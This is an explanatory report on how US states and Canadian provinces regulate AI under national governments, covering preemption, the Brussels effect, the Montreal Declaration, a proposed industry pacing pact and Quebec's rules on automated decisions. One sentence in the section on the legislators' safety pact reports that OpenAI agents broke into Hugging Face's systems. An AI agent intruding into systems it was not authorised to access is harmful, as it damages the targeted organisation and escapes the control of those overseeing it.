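# How states and provinces regulate AI when larger governments also make the rules

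## How states and provinces regulate under larger governments

Several states and provinces now regulate artificial intelligence. Quebec passed rules on automated decisions in 2021, Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and California and New York followed in 2025 with laws for the developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models. The companies under these laws sell worldwide, and many must also comply with the European Union's AI Act, which covers some of the same systems. When a state or province writes AI rules, its national legislature may be able to override them, and the companies they cover may already have built their products around a bigger market's law.

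### Who may make the law

The US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states. Congress's power to regulate commerce between the states is broad enough to support a national AI statute. The states have a general power, called the police power, to govern for public health, safety and welfare, and most consumer, employment, insurance and injury law comes from it. If valid federal and state laws conflict, the federal law prevails under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, courts also stop states from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it, even where Congress has passed no law.

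Canada's Constitution Act, 1867 lists the subjects on which Parliament and the provinces may each legislate. Parliament's include trade and commerce, banking and criminal law. The provinces' include "property and civil rights", which covers contracts, most employment law and much of consumer protection and privacy. Subjects on neither list go mostly to Parliament, whereas in the United States they are left to the states. Federal law prevails in a conflict, as it does in the United States, but Canadian courts do not infer that Parliament has taken over a whole subject merely because it has legislated on it, so a province can usually add to a federal rule.

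AI is not on any of these lists. States and provinces could act without waiting for larger governments because a rule about software that screens job applicants is an employment rule, and a rule about a chatbot's warnings is a consumer rule.

### Why there was no national statute

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a federal package called Bill C-27, would have regulated AI systems used in commercial activities across the country, according to Fasken's *Prorogation's Digital Impact* (2025). It lapsed on January 6, 2025, when the Governor General prorogued Parliament (ended the session) at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request, according to DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025). Prorogation ends every pending bill. To revive a bill, a government must reintroduce it and take it through three readings in each house, as the law firm Blakes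 explained in *Digital Policy Issues Face Uncertain Future After Prorogation of Parliament* (2025).

Ottawa has since chosen narrower bills. Bill C-34, from June 10, 2026, would put a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots (Ridder, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, 2026). Bill C-36 followed five days later and would replace a federal privacy law that dates from before "artificial intelligence (AI) at scale" (Government of Canada, 2026). It has provisions on automated decision-making but no standalone AI statute (Gowling WLG, 2026). This fits the national AI strategy, which promised targeted legislation for AI risks (DLA Piper, *Canada tables Bill C-36*, 2026). Even if Parliament passes both bills, Canada will have no general AI law.

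Federal politicians have argued as much about stopping states from regulating AI as about what a national rule should contain. In 2025 a group of Republican senators proposed a moratorium, a federal ban for a fixed period on making or enforcing state AI laws, and the Senate rejected it. That December, President Trump set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, using an executive order rather than a statute. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Key Democrats and Republicans attacked a House draft that month, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

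The position had not changed by early December 2026. When the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology firms, released its yearly survey of state bills on December 1, it was still calling for "a consistent national approach" (CCIA, 2026). Democrats had won both chambers of the next Congress in the November midterm elections. Writing after the vote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) considered a federal standard possible and expected the patchwork of state laws to survive.

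### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer written for Congress, distinguishes express preemption, in which the text of a federal law explicitly displaces state law, from two implied forms, conflict preemption and field preemption.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is an example of express preemption because it bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the Act prevented states from enforcing their own guidelines on fare advertising, because the guidelines referred to fares and were likely to affect them.

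How much state law a preemption clause displaces depends on its exact wording. The Court reads "related to" broadly. It reads "covering", the word in the railroad safety statute, more narrowly, so that a federal rule displaces a state one only if it largely absorbs the same subject. Where a statute forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, such a requirement is preempted even if a company could easily obey both. The Court also requires a preemption clause to regulate private parties rather than give orders to states. The airline clause passes that test because it in effect gives airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules. A federal moratorium on state AI laws would have to pass the same test.

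Conflict preemption needs no special wording in the federal law. It applies when nobody could obey both the federal and the state law. The Court's example is a federal law against selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law against selling those with less than 8%, which together would leave growers with no avocados they could lawfully sell. It also applies when a state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted. This second test is looser and probably matters more for AI. In 2000 the Court blocked an injury claim against Honda over a car with no driver's airbag because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints. A permissive federal standard can therefore limit what states demand.

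Field preemption occurs when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states may not regulate the field. The registration of foreigners is one such field. Federal law requires foreigners to carry registration documents, and Arizona made violating that requirement a state crime too. The Supreme Court struck down Arizona's provision in 2012, even though the provision required nothing that federal law did not.

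Both forms of implied preemption depend on an existing federal law. Without a comprehensive federal AI statute, a company challenging a state AI law has little to cite, which helps explain why opponents of state regulation keep asking Congress for an express preemption clause. Courts sometimes also presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police powers, though Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. In the long-running policy dispute over preemption, supporters want uniform rules written by expert federal agencies. Opponents value state experimentation and legislators who are closer to voters, and argue that state injury law covers harms the federal rules missed.

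### How a rule spreads without displacing another

A large market's rules can also change conduct far outside its territory without overriding other governments' laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules when companies adopt them worldwide or other governments copy them.

EU rules spread abroad first through the size of the EU market, which has about 450 million consumers. Few global companies would give them up to avoid a rule. If making two versions of a product costs more than building everything to the EU standard, a company will use that standard everywhere, even though no other legislature has voted for it. For example, the EU required a common charging port on new phones from the end of 2024, and Apple switched its new iPhones to that port worldwide in 2023. Legislators elsewhere copy the rule later. Companies that already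 meet it have a reason to want their competitors under it too, and legislators can borrow a finished text instead of drafting one.

The process often stops at the second step because offering two versions of software can be cheap. A website can show a consent notice in France and leave it out in Texas. Rules about how a developer trains or tests a model before release should be harder to confine to one place, because training a large model is very expensive and the developer sells the same model in many countries.

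The California effect is the same process inside the United States, where a large state's stricter rule becomes the national practice. Cars are the standard example. California limited tailpipe emissions in the 1960s, before the federal government did. The Clean Air Act now forbids states to set emission standards for new vehicles, but California, because it acted first, may ask the Environmental Protection Agency for a waiver. Since 1977 other states have been free to adopt standards identical to California's, and more than a dozen have.

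California accounts for roughly a tenth of the country's new car sales, or about a third together with the states that follow its emissions rules. For a time, carmakers built two versions of their cars, including "49-state cars" that could not be registered new in California. As more states adopted California's rules, it made more sense to build a single version of many models for the whole country. In 1990, Congress also tightened the national limits, bringing them closer to California's.

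All of this depended on federal permission, which the federal government can withdraw. In May 2025 Congress passed resolutions cancelling the waivers behind several California vehicle rules, including one that would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. President Trump signed them on June 12, and California and other states sued the same day. State AI laws start from a stronger position because no federal statute imposes a general ban on them and California needs no waiver to regulate an AI developer, but Congress could change that with a single clause in a statute.

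### Copy, fill, defer or resist

A smaller government that legislates under a larger one's rules can copy a rule, fill a gap, defer to an equivalent rule, or resist.

US states copy AI laws mostly from one another. Legislators "often borrow or mimic" each other's bills, according to CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The fullest evidence comes from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) by Babwah Brennen, director of the Center on Technology Policy at New York University. By July 1, 2026, states had enacted 14 laws that year on companion chatbots, which are programs that imitate a friend or partner, and most of these laws built on the California and New York laws of 2025. States can also copy only part of a law. Connecticut adopted the whistleblower protections from California's and New York's laws on frontier AI models but left out the risk assessments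 and incident reports.

States have had less success copying the EU. Broad bills like the EU AI Act were already somewhat rare in the states before 2026, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), and Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. If the Brussels effect reaches American AI companies, it probably does so more through their own product decisions than through state legislatures.

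In November 2026, Saskatchewan moved to fill a gap by introducing a bill on deceptive AI content that would require people to disclose their use of AI in certain circumstances. The province calls the bill the first Canadian legislative framework on the subject, according to *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content* (Kervin, 2026).

A government defers when it accepts compliance with another government's equivalent rule in place of its own. California's frontier law, for instance, lets state officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule if it is at least as strict as the state's. In Canadian privacy law, the larger government defers to the smaller. Ottawa treats the private-sector privacy statutes of Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec as "substantially similar" to the federal one and leaves much of the oversight to provincial regulators, according to MLT Aikins'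 *Implications of Canada's proposed privacy overhaul Bill C-36 for organizations* (2026). Bill C-36 would keep that mechanism, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* (2026). Deference spares companies a second set of paperwork, but an official has to judge whether the two rules are equivalent.

Illinois resisted federal pressure by passing a frontier model bill in 2026, after the White House had threatened to sue states with AI laws and withhold federal grants from them. The legislature's vote was almost unanimous. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," the sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press. The bill also copied from California and New York and filled a gap in federal law by requiring independent audits, so the four responses can overlap in one statute.

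It is hard to tell how much the federal threats deterred other states. Babwah Brennen counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. Lawmakers had also turned towards child safety and data centers, which the executive order had marked as safe from federal challenge. But both subjects would probably have drawn attention anyway, and the states that held back did not obviously differ from the others by party or by how much federal broadband money they stood to lose.

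### How many laws there are

Babwah Brennen's center counted 159 AI laws enacted in 46 states in 2025. By July 1, 2026, it had counted 109 for the year, slightly fewer than the 121 at the same point in 2025. It counts data center laws separately. The 2026 total will be higher, since California had enacted none by July and has since passed several bills on chatbots and digital replicas, according to CCIA.

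Other trackers give lower totals for 2025, presumably because they define an AI law differently. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, put the total at roughly 100 laws in 38 states. The tracking firm MultiState found that 136 of 1,136 bills had passed, and the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) reports that only 26 of the 136 regulated AI directly.

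## The Montreal Declaration and other principles without legal force

The Université de Montréal launched the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence in December 2018, three years before Quebec legislated on automated decisions. The declaration sets out ethical principles for AI as a whole. It is soft law, a term for principles, declarations and guidance that recommend conduct but carry no legal penalty. Any person, company or public body can sign it, and nobody can sue a signatory for ignoring it.

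### A year of consultation

The university presented a first draft at a forum in early November 2017. The philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac led the drafting team, which included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, two law professors, and Joëlle Pineau, a McGill University professor who also directed Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal. Over the following year, about 15 workshops drew more than 500 citizens, experts and representatives of interested groups, according to the Montreal Declaration website.

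The draft was based on seven values, and the final text has ten principles. According to the Montreal Declaration team's account of the process, the final text dropped justice and knowledge as headings and added solidarity, equity, inclusion, caution and environmental sustainability. The public's influence on these changes is harder to tell, because the published record gives little detail about who attended the workshops or how the drafters handled disagreement.

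The province helped launch the declaration through its research funding agency, the Fonds de recherche du Québec, according to the Université de Montréal's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). No legislature voted on the text.

### What the principles ask of a developer

The ten principles of the Montreal Declaration (2018) are well-being, autonomy, privacy and intimacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development. Each consists of a general sentence followed by four to ten more specific points. Many of these points are so broad that almost any product would satisfy them. For example, AI systems must "help individuals improve their living conditions".

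Other principles would take real work to follow. Under democratic participation, people must be able to get a justification, in language they understand, for any AI decision that affects their life, quality of life or reputation. The justification should take "the same form as the justification we would demand of a human". A company selling loan-scoring software would have to be able to tell a rejected applicant which factors counted most, and a page of statistics would not be enough. Under the same principle, users should be able to tell a chatbot from a person easily, and authorities and affected people should be told about errors, security breaches and data leaks. California has since turned similar ideas into legal duties.

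Under the prudence principle, a system must meet "strict reliability, security, and integrity requirements" before release, and public authorities must have access to the tests. If misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety, the Declaration advises restricting public access to the algorithm. But it also holds that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all". A developer could therefore cite the Declaration to justify either publishing a powerful model or withholding it. The Declaration anticipates such conflicts and asks readers to let each principle limit the others, but it creates no body to set those limits.

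Under the responsibility principle, only human beings can be held responsible, and a person should take the final decision in serious matters, where time and circumstances permit. One point favours developers by stating that if a system proven reliable causes harm when used as intended, "it is not reasonable to place blame on the people involved". Blame and legal liability differ, but product liability law in many places makes manufacturers pay for defective products without proof of fault. On this point, the Declaration may be more lenient towards developers than existing law.

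### Signatures and influence

The Montreal Declaration's *Les organismes et entreprises signataires de la Déclaration* lists 306 signatory organisations, including a school of information science in Morocco, several French companies and Quebec's professional order of human resources advisers. The Declaration is available in ten languages. It has clearly spread further than a provincial statute could, but a signature is little evidence of what the signatory did next.

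*Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité* (Bretel, 2023) examined the Declaration's real effect on organisations, particularly in Quebec. Bretel contacted nearly 150 signatories and obtained about ten interviews, with participants ranging from investment funds and software companies to artists and human rights institutes. One organisation had an ethicist supervise its project from design to market. Another wanted to show users how its model reached its results, so that they could draw their own conclusions. A third described one-member-one-vote governance, which is standard in cooperatives. Several had signed after a bad experience such as harassment, plagiarism or identity theft.

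These interviews show that some signatories take the principles seriously. They are weak evidence that the Declaration changed anyone's conduct, because organisations that already cared about ethics were more likely both to sign and to answer Bretel. They also provide little information about the roughly 140 signatories that gave no interview.

Claims of wider influence come largely from people involved with the Declaration. The Montreal Declaration (2022) team published an activity report on four years of initiatives "carried out on the basis of or inspired by" the principles. The report drew on a consultation with the Declaration's authors, their partners and signatory organisations, all of whom had some reason to see an effect.

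Documented evidence of the Declaration's influence is more limited. Dilhac presented it to the House of Commons ethics committee, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, but this does not show that any federal text borrowed from it. At the launch, Quebec's chief scientist, Rémi Quirion, expected a new observatory on the social effects of AI, now called Obvia, to build on the principles. That is an institutional link to a research network, not to a rule. Translations and foreign signatures are evidence that the Declaration had readers abroad, but not that it shaped international texts. Shared vocabulary proves little, since dozens of AI ethics documents from those years use words like fairness, privacy and responsibility.

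### Quebec's public bodies and the call for a framework law

In April 2023 the Quebec government asked its innovation council, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, to lead a public reflection on how to govern AI. The council's report, *Prêt pour l'IA* ("Ready for AI"), published on February 5, 2024, describes how the council brought together nearly 250 experts on six themes. The report contained 12 main recommendations and 25 complementary ones, according to *Ready for AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm BLG.

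Its central proposal was a framework law, a statute that sets general duties and leaves the detail to rules for each sector. The council's reasons, which Obvia (2024) quoted the following month, were that a law would give private companies legal certainty and settle the main directions for sectoral rules. Obvia noted that Quebec then had no law specific to AI, although other rules covered parts of the field. One was Law 25, the privacy statute that contains the province's rules on automated decisions.

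The Quebec government first responded by regulating its own use of AI. The council had recommended a public register of the AI systems used across the provincial administration. The government then announced that public bodies must declare every AI project to the Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology and follow any AI recommendation or framework the ministry issues.

Quebec's principles for public bodies read like the Montreal Declaration but have a different standing. The ministry's statement of principles for the responsible use of AI covers fairness, security, transparency, explainability and responsibility, among other matters. A public body that disregards it is disobeying an instruction from its own government, whereas a private company can disregard the Declaration without legal consequences. Even so, a citizen harmed by a public body's software might not be able to rely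 on the ministry's principles in court.

The council's influence is also much easier to document than the Declaration's. In its AI measures for 2024 to 2026, the Gouvernement du Québec lists the council's recommendations among its sources, along with the needs of public bodies and practice elsewhere. The council had a government mandate and addressed its proposals to a ministry that could carry them out, which probably explains most of the difference.

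### The arguments over soft law

Bengio argued for the Declaration in The Conversation soon after the launch. He described it as "forged on the basis of vast consensus" among philosophers, sociologists, jurists, AI researchers and the public, and saw its principles as a basis for new rules. On this view, soft law prepares for legislation by settling what people want before anyone drafts a statute. The Declaration allows for this. It says its principles could be "interpreted in legal fashion" and describes them as subject to revision as the technology changes.

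A second advantage of soft law is speed. One signatory told Bretel that law is strong but slow, so it makes sense to start with ethical principles even if they are less binding. Soft law can also extend beyond the province's jurisdiction. Quebec's legislature cannot tell a company in Lyon how to design software for French customers, but the company can sign the Declaration.

The consensus may mean less than it appears to, because people readily agree to a principle that doesn't bind them. A bill with fines would have brought lobbyists into the workshops and forced the drafters to decide, for instance, how much testing is enough. Ethics codes for engineers or doctors are often just as vague, but they are backed by licences, complaints procedures and officials who can end a career. The Declaration has nothing comparable. The social scientist Jonathan Roberge and his colleagues go further and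 argue that the way it defines the problems of AI neutralises criticism, because it acknowledges dangers vaguely while taking the technology's spread for granted.

The more serious worry is that ethics becomes a substitute for law. The signatory who praised the speed of ethics also told Bretel that ethicists now regulate new technologies for increasingly long periods, because organisations find this cheaper and more flexible. A lawyer close to the same organisation was angry with ethicists for doing what he saw as lawyers' work. Other participants supported the Declaration but wanted more binding protection of people's rights.

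Quebec's history does not fully support either side. The Declaration did not prevent the legislature from passing binding rules on automated decisions in 2021. But those rules were in privacy law, and more than five years after the Declaration's launch, the province's advisers were still asking for a general AI statute.

### Legislators ask for a voluntary pact

In September 2026, state legislators who had sponsored frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois also turned to soft law. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), they asked the leading laboratories to agree on how fast to proceed, under a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The signatories were Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, and Scott Wiener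 of California.

OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face that July, and new details of the attack prompted the lawmakers' call for an industry-wide safety pact. The call also came as OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability, according to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

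Bores and the other legislators gave the same reason as Bretel's signatory, which was that they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They wrote that they did not see a pact as a replacement for state, federal or international measures. Their proposal was much narrower than the Montreal Declaration, which addresses everyone and leaves each signatory to judge its own conduct. The pact would bind a few competitors to each other and let outsiders check whether they complied. The statement does not say what pace is safe, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that cheated.

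A pact suits this problem better than individual promises because a laboratory that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. More than a thousand AI company employees made that point in July. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing these tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

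Competition law may be an obstacle, because agreements between rivals to hold back a product can be illegal. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argued that joint testing and information sharing could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter companies even where cooperation was plainly beneficial. An agreement on the pace of development would presumably raise more suspicion than sharing test results.

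KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), a local television report from the day after the statement, included no reply from any AI company. The closest thing to a reply came on September 9, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2026). Lehane promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support", including shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but he did not mention the legislators' proposal. He also argued against relying on soft law, writing that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and that the laboratories largely set their own rules for frontier risks.

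Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly endorsed it. On September 15 Lehane disclosed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). If so, those talks probably began before the legislators spoke, and their statement is unlikely to have caused them. President Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax" the same week. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists his opposition, competition and the profit motive among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

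The White House nevertheless published its own voluntary accord on AI safety practices on September 29, with six signatories, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported. In early December those companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) accepted dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January, when each company also aims to have an independent board committee review compliance.

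None of these deadlines limits the pace of development or sets when the auditors must finish their work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

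## Quebec's Law 25 on automated decisions

Quebec's binding rule on automated decisions is a single section, 12.1, of a privacy statute. The province has regulated how private companies handle personal information since 1994. It was the first in Canada to do so, and the federal equivalent took full effect only in January 2004, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. Law 25 rewrote much of the Quebec statute and added section 12.1. The government introduced it as Bill 64 in June 2020, and the legislature passed it on September 21, 2021, according to the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Act to modernize legislative provisions as regards the protection of personal information* (2021). Section 12.1 came into force on September 22, 2023, according to Fasken's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector annotated*.

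Section 12.1 does not use the term AI. It covers decisions made by software alone, whether the software uses a points formula from the 1980s or a neural network.

### What a company must do

The current section 12.1 of the *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (LégisQuébec, 1993) applies when a company uses personal information to make a decision "based exclusively on an automated processing" of it. The company must tell the person this no later than when it tells them the decision.

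On request, the company must inform the person of the personal information it used, "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters" behind the decision, and their right to have the information corrected. It must also let the person put their case to an employee who is "in a position to review the decision", so a call-centre agent reading from a script would not qualify. But the act does not require the employee to change the decision or to give reasons for leaving it unchanged.

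Explaining a decision is probably the hardest duty to meet. A company that uses a simple scorecard can see the main factors directly, but one that uses a model combining thousands of inputs has to estimate which ones mattered for a particular applicant, and different methods of estimating can give different answers. Section 12.1 sets no standard of accuracy for the explanation and contains no exception for trade secrets. Industry associations asked for "pragmatic" readings of the law in IAB Canada's *Automated Processing/Artificial Intelligence Disclosures* (2022), before the section took effect.

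A company that fails to inform the person, or to hear them, faces an administrative penalty of up to C$10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The act sets a higher maximum of C$25 million or 4% of turnover for penal offences, but its list of those offences does not mention section 12.1. A company could still face the higher fine if it defied an order from the regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, or if a court treated the decision itself as an unlawful use of personal information. A company can avoid an administrative penalty by promising the regulator that it will fix the problem and then doing so.

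Companies may worry more about lawsuits. A court must award at least C$1,000 in punitive damages when a breach of the act causes injury and is intentional or grossly negligent. If a court applied that minimum to each of 50,000 customers in a class action, the total would be C$50 million.

### When the data leaves Quebec

Before sending personal information outside Quebec, whether to another province or another country, a company must carry out a privacy impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people concerned. Under section 17, the company must consider how sensitive the information is, what the recipient will use it for, what safeguards will protect it, and what privacy law applies at the destination. The transfer may go ahead only if the information would receive "adequate protection", and the company and the recipient must sign an agreement that reflects the assessment.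 The same rules apply when a company hires someone outside Quebec to process the information.

The company does this assessment itself and needs no approval from the regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information. The act does not list skipping the assessment among the specific failures it penalizes. In *Transparence et vie privée* (2026), its five-yearly review of the law, the Commission asked the legislature to add a penalty for this.

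### A refused loan in Montreal

Suppose a Montreal resident applies online for a C$5,000 loan from a local finance company. The company rents scoring software that a Texas vendor runs on its own servers. Before using the software, the company must assess the privacy risks, including those of sending the data to Texas. It must also tell the applicant that her information might leave the province.

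Suppose a lender's software refuses a woman's loan application. The lender must tell her in the refusal email that no human took part in the decision. When she asks why, she learns that the main factors were an unpaid phone bill and a recent change of address. She paid that bill months ago, so she can have the record corrected. If the lender consulted a credit report, a separate section of the act requires the lender to give her the report's contents on request and explain how to have it corrected. The lender must also keep the information it used for at least a year.

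She then writes to a loan officer who can review the refusal. The officer may approve the loan or refuse it again, because the act gives her no right to credit. If the lender ignores her, she can complain to the Commission, which can investigate and order a remedy.

The duties under section 12.1 fall on the lender because it makes the decision. A lender that cannot get an explanation from its vendor will break the law, so it has a strong reason to require one in the contract. The rule can therefore affect a software company in Texas that has no office or customers of its own in Quebec.

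If she had applied to a bank, the answer would probably be different, because banks fall under the federal privacy act, which has no specific rule on automated decisions.

### What Quebec took from the EU

The model for section 12.1 was Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

| | Quebec, section 12.1 | EU, Article 22 and related articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
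| Starting point | A company may automate any decision if it gives notice | A person has a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision, unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents |
| Decisions covered | All fully automated decisions that use personal information | Only those with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Notice | By the time the person learns of the decision | Generally when the company collects the data |
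| Explanation | Reasons, principal factors and parameters, on request | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" |
| Human role | An employee who can review the decision hears the person | The person can obtain human intervention and contest the decision |
| Maximum administrative penalty | C$10 million or 2% of turnover | €20 million or 4% of turnover |

Quebec's law applies to decisions based exclusively on automated processing, wording taken almost directly from the EU's rule, but it doesn't restrict those decisions as the EU does. A Quebec lender can automate loan refusals without having to justify the automation under one of the three exceptions that bind a European lender. Colorado later made a similar choice, relying on notice and review rights rather than a ban.

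Quebec's law goes further than the GDPR in other respects. In Quebec, a streaming service must notify a person if its software denies them a free trial. Article 22 of the GDPR probably wouldn't apply to that decision, because the effect is too small. Quebec's wording on explanations is also more specific. European lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR required an explanation of the individual decision or only a general account of the system, until the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that people must be able to understand how their own data was used.

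The reform as a whole brought Quebec closer to the GDPR, according to BLG's compliance guide *Québec Privacy Law Reform* (2022). The Commission d'accès à l'information now says the province has reached the EU's standard. That seems generous for automated decisions, since Law 25 lacks the GDPR's restriction on them and carries a lower penalty. Still, the reform is a clear case of the Brussels effect working through a legislature, which has been rare in US states.

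### The word "exclusively"

If the lender instead sends each score to a clerk, who confirms 300 refusals a day and almost never disagrees, the lender can argue that section 12.1 no longer applies because a human took part. The act does not define "exclusively" or set a minimum for what the human must do.

The EU's rule has the same problem with the word "solely", but regulators and courts there have narrowed the gap it leaves. European privacy regulators have advised that a human check counts only if it is meaningful and the person doing it has the authority to change the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Quebec's courts may find this reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. Quebec's public bodies have a nearly identical rule, and Gouvernement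 du Québec's *Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels* lists questions for checking whether a planned decision is covered.

Law 25's narrow wording matters more as more offices use language models. A manager who asks a model to rank 200 job applicants, and then interviews only the top five, has used software to reject most of them. The manager still made the final choice, so the rejected applicants may have no right to a notice or an explanation.

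The federal privacy bill of 2022 proposed a broader rule, covering any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Nearly every office decision now involves some software, so people who received a notice with each one would soon stop reading them. None of the 38 recommendations in the privacy chapter of the Commission's 2026 review would extend Quebec's rule beyond decisions based "exclusively" on automated processing, although one would require an algorithmic impact analysis for AI systems meant to automate decisions about people.

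### The financial regulator's guideline

Quebec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), has taken the broader approach for the companies it supervises. It published its final AI guideline on April 7, 2026, after a consultation the previous fall. The guideline covers insurers, financial services cooperatives, trust companies and deposit institutions authorised in Quebec (Décary-Kostiw, Morisset and Godbout, 2026, *Quebec's AMF Issues Guideline on the Use of AI for Financial Institutions*). It takes effect on May 1, 2027, the same day as a federal guideline on model risk for banks and other federally regulated institutions.

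The AMF's *Guideline for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies to any use of AI by an institution, whether or not it involves client records. Unlike Law 25's rules on automated decisions, it is not limited to decisions based exclusively on automated processing. Institutions should classify their AI systems by risk, manage significant risks across the whole organisation, keep governance documents for each stage of a system's life and treat clients fairly. How much each institution must do depends on its size, its complexity and the risks it takes.

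These are expectations, not statutory rights, so a refused borrower could not sue on the guideline alone. Institutions have more reason to follow it than signatories have to follow the Montreal Declaration, because the AMF supervises institutions continuously and can intervene if one is badly run. The guideline was the first on AI from a provincial financial regulator, according to BLG's *Québec's AMF lays out its expectations for the use of AI* (2026).

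### Enforcement so far

The Commission can open an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint, including an anonymous one. Its best-known orders against AI systems are based on rules other than section 12.1. In December 2021 it ordered Clearview AI, an American company that had built a facial recognition database from photographs on the web, to stop collecting images of people in Quebec without consent and to delete those it held. In 2022 it examined a school authority that used an algorithm to predict which pupils would drop out, and found that generating the predictions counted as collecting personal information. In 2025 it barred the grocery chain Metro from introducing facial recognition against shoplifters without customers' express consent.

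These cases show that the Commission is willing to act against AI systems and foreign companies, but they provide little evidence about how well the rule on automated decisions works. A person who never receives a notice may not suspect that software made the decision, and so has no reason to complain. Most people who do receive one will probably not pursue the matter over a small loan.

In its 2026 review, the Commission d'accès à l'information questioned whether laws of this kind adequately protect individuals by giving them more information and control, when organisations know far more than they do. It also observed that procedural duties can burden harmless projects while letting risky ones proceed once the paperwork is in order. The Commission thought it was too early to measure all of Law 25's effects, and described an urgent need for more money and staff.

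### How federal privacy law gives way

Canada's federal cabinet can exempt organisations in a province from the federal private-sector privacy act if it finds the province's own law "substantially similar". The exemption covers information they collect, use and disclose within the province. This is the reverse of US preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Quebec received its exemption in 2003, before the federal act took full effect.

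The federal government checks whether the provincial law has the same basic privacy principles, an independent regulator with power to investigate, and a limit on collecting information for inappropriate purposes. A province can go beyond the federal act and still qualify, as Quebec did when it added section 12.1.

The exemption from the federal act does not cover federally regulated businesses, such as banks, airlines and telephone companies, or information that crosses a provincial or national border in the course of business. The Montreal lender that sends data to Texas may therefore have to comply with both the federal act and Quebec's law. Ottawa could also withdraw the exemption, but Quebec's law would remain valid and companies would have to comply with both. A preemption clause in a US federal statute would instead override the state rule.

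### The failed federal AI act and its successors

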